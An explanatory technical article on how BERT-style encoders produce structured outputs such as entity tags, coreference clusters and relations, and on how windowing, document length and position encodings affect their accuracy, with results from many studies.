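# BERT-style encoders for structured prediction: how long and noisy inputs mislead them

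## How a pretrained encoder produces a structured output

An encoder is a transformer neural network that reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and returns one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Programmers use encoders to turn free text into records, such as the drugs in a clinical note, the companies in a news story, or who works for whom. These tasks are called structured prediction because the parts of the output depend on one another. If "Okafor" is the second half of a person's name, the word before it must be part of the same name.

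Long and noisy inputs lead encoders into errors, and the errors enter at different points between the raw text and the finished record. A short text is enough to show where those points are:

> Ada Okafor joined Brightwell in March. She runs the laboratory.

The text names a person, Okafor, and an organisation, Brightwell. Okafor works for Brightwell, and "She" refers to Okafor. A program has to recover these facts from a string of characters.

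### From text to vectors

The program first splits the text into tokens, the units that the encoder reads. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on "less" to show that it continues a word. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that about 8% of the words in their English data were split. In the example, "joined" almost certainly stays whole and "Okafor" probably does not. Names tend to be rare words, so they are especially likely to be split, and many extraction tasks are about names.

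Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT. BERT adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position and a third that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to. The next step does not account for token order, so without the position vectors, "Okafor" would get the same vector in "Okafor joined Brightwell" as in "Brightwell joined Okafor". BERT learned position vectors for only 512 positions, so it has none for tokens beyond that.

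### Self-attention

So far the vector for "She" contains nothing about Ada Okafor. Self-attention is the operation that moves information between tokens, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys only set the weights: the better the query of "She" matches the key of "Ada", the more "Ada" contributes to the new vector for "She". The value is the content that "Ada" contributes. For a token i that draws on tokens j:

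αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product of a query and a key, d is the number of entries in each (64 in the smaller BERT), and oᵢ is the result for token i. The sum in the denominator runs over every token in the window, the stretch of text the encoder reads in one pass. Dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would leave training with almost no signal to learn from.

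The attention weight αᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for any one token add up to 1. If none of the words in the example is split, there are twelve tokens, including the full stops. If "She" has a scaled score of 3 with "Ada" and 0 with each of the other eleven tokens, then "Ada" gets a weight of about 0.65 and every other token about 0.03.

Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The smaller BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. After the heads, a small network transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the new vectors. Some heads learn a recognisable task. For mentions of a person or thing, Clark and colleagues checked whether the word each head weighted most was an earlier mention of the same person or thing. One head in the fifth layer was right 65%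 of the time without being trained for this task, against 52% for a rule that picks the nearest earlier mention with the same main word. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, which leaves open how such a head behaves over longer distances.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The matrices start as random numbers and are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from ordinary, unlabeled text. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the rest. If "joined" is among the chosen tokens, the network has to infer from "Ada Okafor" on the left and "Brightwell in March" on the right that a verb like "joined" belongs there. They replaced the chosen token with a mask symbol in 80% of cases and with a random token in 10%, and left it unchanged in the remaining 10%. They used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in later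 use, so a network that had made predictions only at mask symbols would then face unfamiliar input.

Reading in both directions helps a lot when the output is a stretch of text. Devlin and colleagues compared two versions of BERT, both trained only to predict words and on the same data, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages of Wikipedia. The version that used the words on both sides scored 87.9, while the version that used only the words to the left scored 77.8.

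Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. The programmer puts a small output layer on top of the encoder, and training adjusts the two together. This takes little computation. Each result in *BERT* needed at most an hour of fine-tuning on a single Google Cloud TPU. The pretrained vectors already contain much of the information the task needs. When Devlin and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a new network on top of it, the score for finding names fell from 96.4 to 96.1.

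### The kinds of output

The simplest structure is one tag per token. In the B/I/O scheme, B marks the first token of a name, I a later token of the same name, and O everything else, and a suffix gives the type:

| Ada | Okafor | joined | Brightwell | in | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | O |

*Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016) describes a scheme that tags the first word of a name B, the rest of the name I, and words outside any name O. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a widely used collection labelled with persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names, uses B only for a name that directly follows another of the same type. Neither scheme can mark a name inside another name. When a word is split into several tokens, BERT's tagger uses the vector of the first one. A tagger that decides each token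 separately can produce sequences that are impossible under the first scheme, such as I-ORG straight after B-PER, unless the output layer forbids them.

Another kind of output layer scores spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens. For SQuAD, BERT learns a start vector S and an end vector E. The span from token i to token j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where Tᵢ is the encoder's final vector for token i. The answer is the highest-scoring span with j ≥ i. Entity extractors score many spans at once and give each a type. The number of possible spans grows quickly with input length, from 78 for 12 tokens to 131,328 for 512 tokens.

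Coreference resolution clusters mentions that refer to the same thing, here "Ada Okafor" and "She". A common method links each mention to one earlier mention or to none, and mentions connected by links form a cluster. One wrong link can therefore merge the clusters of two different people.

Relation extraction labels pairs of entities. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) trains an encoder for this task. The encoder receives the text with marks around both names and their types, and it chooses one label from a fixed list that includes "no relation". For Okafor and Brightwell, the right label would be something like "employee of". A document with 40 names has 1,560 ordered pairs, most of which are unrelated.

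### Scoring the output

Per-token accuracy is a poor measure when nearly every token is tagged O, so researchers count whole entities or relations. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Papers report F1 on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, fine-tuned BERT with plain B/I/O tags reached an F1 of 92.4 in its smaller version and 92.8 in its larger one.

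Suppose the correct entities are "Ada Okafor" (person) and "Brightwell" (organisation), and a system returns "Okafor" and "Brightwell" with the right labels. Under exact matching, "Brightwell" is correct, "Okafor" is a wrong answer and "Ada Okafor" is a missed one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Under relaxed matching, which accepts a partial overlap with the right label, F1 is 1. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.84 under relaxed matching and 0.76 under exact matching for the same BERT model.

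### Encoders beside generative models in 2026

Large language models can also do all of these tasks by writing the answer as text, and three studies have compared generative models with encoders. Han and colleagues compared two BERT models with nine open-weight language models on Japanese case reports with 113 entity categories. Christou and Tsoumakas compared RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, with small generative models and with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. de Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, compared encoders with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on hospital notes. The table gives the best F1 in each group. The scoring rules differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

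| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Generative model, prompt only | Fine-tuned generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese clinical entities (Han and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese clinical entities (de Almeida and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Relations, mean of seven general benchmarks (Christou and Tsoumakas) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Encoders outperform models that are only prompted, but lose, sometimes narrowly, to generative models trained on the same examples. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) likewise found fine-tuned open models competitive with encoders on four standard data sets. Performance therefore depends mostly on fine-tuning, not on the kind of network. The prompt-only figures will also become outdated soonest, since newer general models have already replaced the ones tested. The Portuguese comparison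 slightly favors the encoders because de Almeida and colleagues chose the decision threshold that gave each encoder its highest F1.

The gap in the Japanese study between BERT and the larger fine-tuned generative models depends on the limit on output length. A generative model has to write out every entity it finds, while an encoder returns its tags for all the tokens together, however many entities there are. With output limited to 900 tokens, the larger fine-tuned models scored 0.82 to 0.83, below BERT. About a fifth of the sentences hit the limit, and those sentences held about half of the entities. With a limit of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same models scored 0.88 to 0.91.

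To classify relations, RoBERTa needs a person or another program to mark the two names beforehand, and it can only return labels from its list. It also fell further behind on fiction, where the text often only implies how two characters are related, scoring 0.69 against 0.76 for the best small generative model.

Cost is the stronger argument for encoders. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 took almost two minutes per hospital note and cost about $84 per thousand notes. The encoders ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card, so no patient data had to leave the building. Many projects now use both kinds of model. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had large language models label a sample of French medical web pages, trained small annotators on those labels, and ran the annotators over the whole collection for about a tenth of the cost.

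All three comparisons in the table used fairly short inputs: single sentences in the Japanese study, a few sentences or a passage for most of the relations, and at most 512 tokens for the encoders on the Portuguese notes. The results are good evidence that encoders are worth using, but they only weakly indicate how encoders perform on long documents.

### What counts as noisy and what counts as long

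"Noise" refers to both irrelevant text and corrupted text. Irrelevant text consists of well-formed sentences that have no bearing on the correct output, such as a cookie notice or a list of other headlines around the two sentences about Okafor. Such a passage is a distractor, and the part of the input that determines the correct output is the evidence. In corrupted text, misspelling, scanning or a broken page layout has damaged the words, so that "Okafor" becomes "0kaf or". Huang and colleagues found both in their source material, with boilerplate in the web pages and scanning errors in the PDFs.

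The distinction matters because the damage starts in different places. Corruption changes the tokens of the name, and every later step works from the wrong pieces. A distractor leaves the name's tokens alone, but it adds competitors for attention weight and more candidate spans and pairs for the output layer to reject. Deleting the distractor would solve that problem, whereas deleting a corrupted name would lose the answer. (Wrong labels in the training examples also go by the name of noise. They are a fault in the training data, not in the input.)

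What counts as a long input depends on the encoder. For BERT, it is anything over 512 tokens, roughly a page of English, including the two special tokens at the start and end. Even a single sentence can be too long, and Han and colleagues had to split sentences of more than 510 tokens before giving them to BERT. BERT was also trained less on long inputs than its limit suggests, because 90% of its pretraining steps used sequences of only 128 tokens.

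*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ModernBERT, which is designed to replace BERT and accepts 8,192 tokens. Its pretraining masks 30% of tokens and uses 2 trillion tokens of text, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words. It replaces BERT's learned position vectors with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Full self-attention compares every token with every other, so 16 times as many tokens require 256 times as many comparisons. ModernBERT avoids many of these comparisons by limiting attention to nearby tokens in most of its layers.

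An encoder with a window of 8,192 tokens can accept inputs of that length, but there is much less evidence about how well it extracts structure from them. Warner and colleagues found few standard long-text tests for encoders and measured long inputs on document search, which doesn't require spans or tags. Huang and colleagues built a French medical encoder with the same design and window, but tested it only on short inputs.

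## Cutting a long document into windows

A document longer than an encoder's window has to be shortened or divided. BERT's window holds 512 tokens, which is too short for most articles, reports and contracts. Even ModernBERT's window of 8,192 tokens is too short for some documents. In *Attending to Long-Distance Document Context for Sequence Labeling*, Jörke, Gillick and colleagues (2020) tested on English novels that average 133,000 words. Where the document is cut matters because tokens inside a window cannot attend to anything outside it.

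### Truncation

The crudest method keeps the start of the document and discards the rest. Documents in LitBank, a collection of openings from 100 novels with hand-marked entities, are about 2,300 tokens long. With this method, BERT would read roughly the first fifth of each document and tag no entities in the rest.

An encoder can still classify a truncated document correctly if the evidence is near the start. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT-style encoders in two sizes, each with a 512-token and an 8,192-token version, and tested them on long documents. The 512-token versions received only the opening of each document. One dataset consisted of US Supreme Court opinions translated into Polish, about three quarters of them longer than 4,000 tokens. The smaller encoder scored 82.8 with the short window and 84.5 with the long one when classifying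 opinions by area of law, so the opening was usually enough to identify the area. Classifying rulings as liberal or conservative required more of the text, and the score rose from 70.7 with the short window to 77.8 with the long one.

In another of their tasks, the encoder had to check a claim against a plot summary, with the evidence typically late in the summary. It scored 83.7 with the shorter window and 90.2 with the longer one. The lower score is surprisingly high, given that the encoder often did not receive the evidence. A language model had produced the false claims by altering true ones, and their wording may have made some of them recognisable. The longer window raised scores by about 5 points across all five long-document tasks, but by less than 1 point on four older data sets that merely contain some long texts.

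These are classification tasks, and a classifier returns a label even when cutting the text has removed the evidence. A later section covers choosing sentences by relevance, which is a more careful way to shorten a text.

### Separate and overlapping segments

Dividing the document keeps all of its text. With separate segments, the program cuts the text into consecutive pieces and encodes each one alone. Every token gets a vector, but the attention formula sums only over tokens in the same segment, so tokens elsewhere contribute nothing. Suppose the cut falls between "Ada Okafor joined Brightwell in March." and "She runs the laboratory." The vector for "She" then contains no information about Ada Okafor. An output layer can still compare the vectors for "She" and "Ada Okafor", but the encoder computed each without the other.

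Cutting a document can also make names ambiguous. Jörke and colleagues give the example of a sentence in E. M. Forster's *A Room with a View* that mentions Lucy's "letters from Florence". The sentence alone doesn't show whether Florence is a city or a friend, but other mentions in the novel do. A cut can also split a name in two, unless the program cuts only at sentence ends. With a cut every 512 tokens, even tokens 256 apart share a segment only about half of the time.

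Overlapping segments are meant to repair this. Joshi, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, started a new segment of T tokens after every T/2 tokens. Apart from those at the ends of the document, each token then lies in two segments and gets two vectors, r₁ and r₂. A small trained layer merges them:

f = σ(wᵀ[r₁; r₂])

r = f · r₁ + (1 − f) · r₂

Here [r₁; r₂] is the two vectors joined end to end, w is a matrix learned during fine-tuning, and σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector f has as many entries as r₁, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Where an entry of f is 0.8, the merged vector takes 80% of that entry from r₁ and 20% from r₂. Training can therefore favour whichever segment gave the token more useful context.

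With T = 512 and segments that overlap by half, any two tokens up to 256 positions apart share a segment. Every token away from the ends of the document also has at least 128 tokens on both sides in one of its two segments. Tokens more than 512 positions apart never share a segment. Overlapping the segments requires about twice as much encoding. For a document of 4,096 tokens, eight separate segments need an eighth of the token comparisons that full attention would need, and fifteen overlapping segments need just under a quarter.

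### Longer segments made BERT worse

Joshi and colleagues measured both methods on OntoNotes, a collection of about a million words of English news, conversation, web text and scripture. They put BERT underneath an existing output layer for coreference. For every candidate span x, this layer gives each earlier span y a score:

s(x, y) = sₘ(x) + sₘ(y) + s_c(x, y)

sₘ measures how likely a span is to be a mention, and s_c measures how well the two spans fit together. The spans may come from different segments, so the model can still link them across a cut. Segment length changes only the context used to compute each vector.

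Their F1 is the mean of three coreference measures. MUC counts the links between mentions, B³ compares each mention's predicted cluster with its correct one, and CEAF pairs off whole clusters. A separate model for each segment length gave these scores on the development documents:

| Segment length (tokens) | 128 | 256 | 384 | 450 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.4 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
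| BERT-large | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 73.6 |

BERT-base got worse with each increase in window length, even though longer windows give each token more context. BERT-large improved slightly up to 384 tokens, then lost 3.7 points by 512, a length included in its pretraining. Overlapping the windows left BERT-base at 73.9 on the test documents and lowered BERT-large from 76.9 to 76.1, mostly by reducing recall.

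Scores also fell as documents grew:

| Document length (tokens) | Documents | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 128 | 48 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| 128–256 | 54 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| 256–512 | 74 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| 512–768 | 64 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| 768–1,152 | 61 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| over 1,152 | 42 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

Cutting documents into segments cannot be the only reason the score falls as they get longer. At BERT-large's best segment length of 384, every document in the first two rows fits into one segment, but the score still drops by 1.5 points between them. It doesn't drop at all from the third row to the fourth, the first row in which every document needs at least two segments. Longer documents have more mentions and more earlier candidates for each one. The average distance between the first and last mention of the same thing also grows, from 37 tokens in the shortest group to 256 in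 the longest. These differences would make the task harder even for an encoder with an unlimited window.

### Is short pretraining to blame?

Joshi and colleagues think pretraining probably causes the trouble with long segments. BERT's pretraining used 128-token sequences for 90% of its steps, so only the remaining 10% trained the position vectors beyond 128 and attention over longer distances.

Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide a partial test in *SpanBERT*. They pretrained BERT-large again on the same collections of text, with sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout, and the OntoNotes score rose from 77.1 to 78.3. The original BERT had also built each input from two shorter pieces, often from unrelated documents. Replacing these with one continuous passage, and dropping the task of predicting whether the two pieces belong together, raised the score to 78.8.

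The gains are consistent with the explanation, but the retraining also changed the masking and the number of training steps, and the team picked segment lengths from four options between 128 and 512. The gains make it likely that longer pretraining passages help, but they don't show that the penalty for 512-token segments went away. Testing that would require repeating the segment-length comparison with the new encoder.

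BERT-large's results also fit the explanation poorly. A shortage of long training sequences should start to hurt performance soon after 128 tokens, but BERT-large kept improving up to 384 and then lost 2 points by 450. Joshi, Levy and colleagues suggest that larger models may encode longer contexts better, which would explain the later peak but not the sudden fall.

Their fine-tuning set-up is another possible explanation. To save memory, they randomly truncated training documents to 11 segments for BERT-base and 3 for BERT-large, or 1,408 and 1,152 tokens at the best segment lengths. It is unclear whether they used the same counts at other lengths. If they did, BERT-large trained on at most 384 tokens per document with 128-token segments and 1,536 with 512-token segments, so its gain when segment length rose from 128 to 384 might come from training on more text per document. If they used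 fewer segments as the segments grew longer, the 512-token models had less text to train on, which could explain some of their poor scores. Either way, the table does not separate the effect of segment length from the effect of the amount of training text.

### The same comparison with Longformer

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, varied only the length of the encoder's segments on LitBank and always trained the rest of the model on whole documents. The encoder was Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens by limiting which tokens attend to each other. F1 on the validation documents was 80.1 with segments of 512 tokens, 80.2 with 1,024, 80.3 with 2,048 and 80.5 with 4,096, which was long enough to fit each document in one segment.

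Longer windows helped only a little. Going from 512 to 4,096 tokens reduced the errors in which two entities end up in one cluster from 1,318 to 1,266, and the errors in which one entity ends up in several clusters from 1,706 to 1,633. Both fell by about 4%, and the number of missed mentions hardly changed. The effect is probably small because Toshniwal's output layer works across segments. It goes through the mentions in order and compares each one with every entity found so far, even if the entity's earlier mentions were in a different segment.

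Toshniwal credits the longer window with part of Longformer's 4-point advantage over an earlier version of the system, which used SpanBERT and scored 76.5. But Longformer still scored 80.1 with segments cut to 512 tokens, so window length explains only about 0.4 points of that advantage.

The LitBank result shows that a drop at 512 tokens is not a general property of encoders, but it doesn't identify what caused the drop in BERT. Longformer was pretrained on long sequences, and its training documents were also kept whole, so either difference could have prevented the drop.

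### Neighbouring sentences in entity tagging

Many taggers read one sentence at a time, which can be enough for much of their work. Luoma and Pyysalo (2020), in *Exploring Cross-sentence Contexts for Named Entity Recognition with BERT*, measured how much this hurts performance in five languages. In their baseline, BERT read each sentence alone. In a second version, they put the sentence at the start of a 512-token window, filled the rest with the sentences that followed, and kept only the first sentence's tags.

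The same sentence also turns up further along in the windows of its predecessors, where it gets another set of tags each time. In a third version, the program collected all of these and let the most frequent tag win. The F1 scores on the test sets were:

| Language | Sentence alone | With following text | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Dutch | 91.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
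| Finnish | 91.4 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| German | 83.6 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Spanish | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

Context raised scores by 1.6 to 2 points in four of the languages. Following text lowered the score in Spanish, possibly because the Spanish data do not mark where documents begin, so a window could run from one article into the next. Voting scored up to 0.8 points higher than following text on the test sets. Its advantage was more consistent on the development sets, where it scored higher in 281 of 288 combinations of training settings. Devlin and colleagues also used document context to get the F1 of 92.8 they reported for the larger BERT on the English data. Some programmers overlooked this and tried to reproduce the result with single sentences.

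Luoma and Pyysalo also moved each sentence through the window in steps of 32 tokens. Scores tended to be lower near the ends, where a token has context on only one side, but no single position was reliably the best, which is a reason to vote over several positions. In early tests, shuffling the sentences within each document made no significant difference. The tagger probably uses repeated names and the document's general subject more than how one sentence follows from another.

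Luoma and Pyysalo's method takes a lot of computation because every sentence gets a full window of its own. If a window holds 20 sentences, the encoder processes each sentence about 20 times. The vote adds almost no computation, since it uses tags that the second version computes and then discards. Luoma and Pyysalo did not establish how much accuracy would drop if the encoder processed each sentence fewer times.

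Perełkiewicz and colleagues found larger gains in Polish. Their 8,192-token encoders tagged whole documents, while the 512-token encoders tagged the same texts sentence by sentence. F1 rose from 85.5 to 89.2 for the smaller encoder and from 86.8 to 88.7 for the larger one. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison of length. The 512-token encoders had room for several neighbouring sentences but received none. Filling a 512-token window added up to 2 points in the five-language study, so a good part of the Polish gain may not need a longer window. The long versions' extra pretraining is a less likely cause, because the two versions of each encoder score within half a point of each other on the benchmark's shorter tasks.

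Tests of predicting hidden words also hint at how much context is useful. Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026), in *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, hid random tokens in 1,031 excerpts from court decisions and let the encoder read 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens of each. The original encoder gave the right token an average probability of 46%, 58% and 60% respectively (geometric means, converted from the reported losses). Most of the improvement came by 2,048 tokens, but the longer inputs also contain different tokens to predict, so context may not be the only cause.

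### What recent coreference systems do with whole documents

Milan Straka's CorPipe systems have won several rounds of an annual competition in multilingual coreference, and have used longer windows over time. *ÚFAL CorPipe at CRAC 2023* (Straka, 2023) lists inputs longer than 512 tokens among the main improvements in that year's winning system. The system in *CorPipe at CRAC 2025* (Straka, 2025) won again by 8 points, and the one in *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) kept the same design for coreference.

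The 2026 system processes a document one sentence at a time. To each sentence, it adds at most 50 tokens of the text that follows and fills the rest of the window with the text before, where a pronoun's antecedent usually appears. Training uses windows of 512 tokens, but prediction uses 2,560 for all but two of the 27 data sets. BERT's position vectors would not allow this increase, but Straka's encoders can process windows longer than those in training because they represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

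The system scored 77.1 as an ensemble of seven models, against 74.3 for the best entry built on a generative language model. The score depended heavily on encoder size. The best single model, with an encoder of 5.4 billion parameters, scored 76.2, while one with 538 million parameters scored 72.3, below the language model entry. The system can still link a mention only to others in the same window, so it treats a character who goes unmentioned for more than about 2,500 tokens as a new character when they reappear.

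Toshniwal's running list of entities avoids that limit and need not grow with the document. A LitBank document can contain 199 entities, but at any point at most 18 of them have already been mentioned and will be mentioned again. A version that kept only 20 entities in memory and learned which to drop scored 78.8 on the test documents, compared with 80.2 for the version with unlimited memory.

Full-length books remain harder. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) describes tests on French fiction averaging 18,081 tokens per document, where the overall score fell as documents grew while MUC stayed fairly stable. The difference comes from how the measures count errors. If a system splits a character with 200 mentions into two clusters of 100, it loses one of 199 links, so recall under MUC is 99.5%. Recall under B³ is 50%, because each mention has lost half of its cluster.

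The French study addressed this by resolving proper names across the whole document. When two names occur close together often enough, the system decides whether they refer to the same character and applies that decision everywhere, including places where the antecedent is too far away to be considered. B³ rose from 63.0 to 67.3 and the mean of the three measures rose from 72.6 to 74.3, while MUC fell from 94.6 to 94.5.

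### Scores per window and scores per document

A program that splits documents into windows for the encoder may also score each window as if it were a whole document, which can give a higher or lower score than scoring the full text. For example, when the cut falls between the two sentences about Okafor, "She" has no antecedent in its window, so a system that links nothing makes no mistake under window scoring, even though it has missed the only link in the document. Similarly, if a cut separates "Ada" from "Okafor", a tagger can get credit for two fragments without ever returning the full name.

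The score also depends on whether F1 is averaged over windows or computed from all the entities together. Suppose one window contains a single entity, which the tagger finds, and another contains nine, of which it finds three, with no false positives in either. The windows have F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Counting all ten entities together gives an F1 of 0.57.

Overlapping windows can also cause double counting. For entity extraction, Litvak and colleagues used windows of 8,192 tokens with an overlap of 1,024 and scored each window as a separate sequence, without merging the two sets of tags. An entity in the overlap therefore counts twice, and its two copies may have different tags. A program that produces one record per document would have to choose between them, and the score does not include errors in that choice.

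Their F1 was above 0.998 both for the original encoder and for one further pretrained on Russian legislation. This result is weak evidence for long windows, partly because of the scoring and partly because 53,660 of the 53,686 entities in the test texts also occur in the training texts with the same wording and label.

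## Why the same word is tagged differently later in the text

Even when a name and its evidence fit in one window, an encoder can tag the name correctly near the start of the input and wrongly further along. In an example from CoNLL-2003, the BERT tagger used by Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023) in *Technical Report* labelled "Bitar" as a person when given its sentence alone, but as an organisation when another test sentence came first. They attribute the error to position bias, where a prediction depends on a token's position, independently of what the text says.

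But the extra sentence changed the position of "Bitar", the length of the input, and the words around the name. Any of these could have caused the error, and many tests of position bias change more than one of them at a time.

### How position enters the encoder

BERT's position vectors are called a learned absolute encoding, because each one belongs to a fixed position in the window. If tᵢ is the token vector and pᵢ the position vector, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the first layer scores tokens i and j (leaving out the sentence vectors and the scaling) as

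W_Q(tᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(tⱼ + pⱼ)

The dot product of the query and key expands into four terms, one of which, W_Q pᵢ · W_K pⱼ, depends only on the two positions. The formula doesn't force that term to be the same for positions 2 and 3 as for positions 302 and 303, so BERT has to learn from examples that both pairs are neighbours. It can learn some of this. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that RoBERTa's learned position vectors come to resemble sine waves, which helps give nearby tokens high attention scores.

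Relative encodings put the distance between two tokens directly into the attention score. One version for BERT adds a learned vector aᵢⱼ to the key, so the score becomes qᵢ · (kⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / √d. The vector depends only on the distance from i to j, so positions 2 and 3 get the same vector as positions 302 and 303.

Rotary encoding, which ModernBERT uses, gets a similar result without a table of vectors. It splits the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For any given query point and key point, the dot product after rotation depends only on the difference between their rotation angles. If the angle grows by 0.1 radians per token, the angles of neighbouring tokens differ by 0.1 radians anywhere in the text. Different pairs of entries rotate at different speeds.

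The simplest method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, a token 20 places away loses 2 from its score, so it gets about one-seventh the weight of an equally good match with no penalty.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares learned absolute and rotary encodings in a network with one layer and one attention head. The network has to return the token a fixed number of places before the end of a random sequence. With rotary encoding, it generalises to sequences longer than any in training, while with learned absolute encoding it memorises the training positions. Larger networks are less predictable. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), a generative model with ordinary rotary encoding worked well at its training length of about 4,000 tokens, but its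 accuracy on a long-text benchmark fell to nearly zero beyond that. A longer input contains distances that never occurred in training, even if the encoding can express them. However, Straka's coreference encoders worked at five times their training length, so the failure isn't inevitable.

### Short training texts and late positions

A learned absolute encoding has a separate vector for each position in the text. Padding extends short training texts to a common length with empty tokens, which training ignores. The vectors for positions that hold only padding therefore keep their old values, while the matrices that process them change.

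Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, fine-tuned BERT to extract answers from Wikipedia articles and counted how often training updated each position vector. It updated the first in every step and the last in 62.58% of steps. F1 was 65.4 for answers in the first 128 positions, and 58.5, 57.4 and 57.0 in the next three blocks of 128. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't strictly fair, because each block contains different questions. Questions answered at the start of an article may be easier.

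Their remedy is a better test. During fine-tuning, they moved a random amount of the padding from the end of the input to the front, just after BERT's special first token. This pushes the question and passage to later positions without changing a word of either. They then tested BERT on passages of 100 to 800 words. For questions with no answer in the first 100 tokens, the F1 scores were:

| Length of training passages | Ordinary padding | Random padding |
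|---|---|---|
| about 100 words | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| about 250 words | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| about 400 words | 51.5 | 52.4 |

Random padding added almost 4 points after training on the shortest passages, so poorly trained position vectors cause some of the errors. But training on 400-word passages added almost 12 points. Longer passages train the late position vectors and also train BERT to find an answer among more text, which probably accounts for most of the gain.

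Random padding made almost no difference on a set of news articles where most training inputs already filled the window (70.96 without it, 70.93 with it). In document-level relation extraction, it raised BERT's F1 from 73.6 to 73.9. It adds almost no overhead, but is only worth using when the training texts are much shorter than the texts the model will be used on.

Tao and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits more than RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a similar encoder that learns to spot replaced words) because BERT was pretrained mostly on short sequences and the other two only on 512-token sequences. Their results support this when training and test passages have similar lengths. After training on 100-word passages, however, ELECTRA and RoBERTa gained slightly more than BERT. Pretraining on long sequences evidently doesn't prevent the problems caused by fine-tuning on short texts.

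### Repeating a sentence ten times

Sentences in the usual tagging datasets are much shorter than those passages. Ben Amor and colleagues examined two datasets for named entities, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5.0, and two for parts of speech, one of web text and one of tweets. In each dataset, between 74% and 86% of the sequences have at most 25 words. In CoNLL-2003, only 3.5% have 50 or more, and over half of the person names in the training set occur within the first five words of a sequence.

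To measure the effect, they fine-tuned each model on single sentences, leaving out the shortest and longest quarters of the data. They then repeated each test sentence up to ten times in one input, with a separator between copies, and scored each copy on its own. Repetition moves the name to a later position without bringing in unfamiliar words, as joining different sentences would. The F1 scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

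| Model | Position encoding | CoNLL-2003, sentence alone | Fifth copy | Tenth copy | OntoNotes, sentence alone | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | learned absolute | 90.7 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| ELECTRA | learned absolute | 91.0 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 78.6 |
| ERNIE | learned absolute | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| BERT | relative, in the key | 90.5 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 79.0 |
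| BERT | relative, in key and query | 90.3 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| RoFormer | rotary | 85.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 | learned absolute | 79.2 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| BLOOM | linear penalty | 75.2 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 58.8 |

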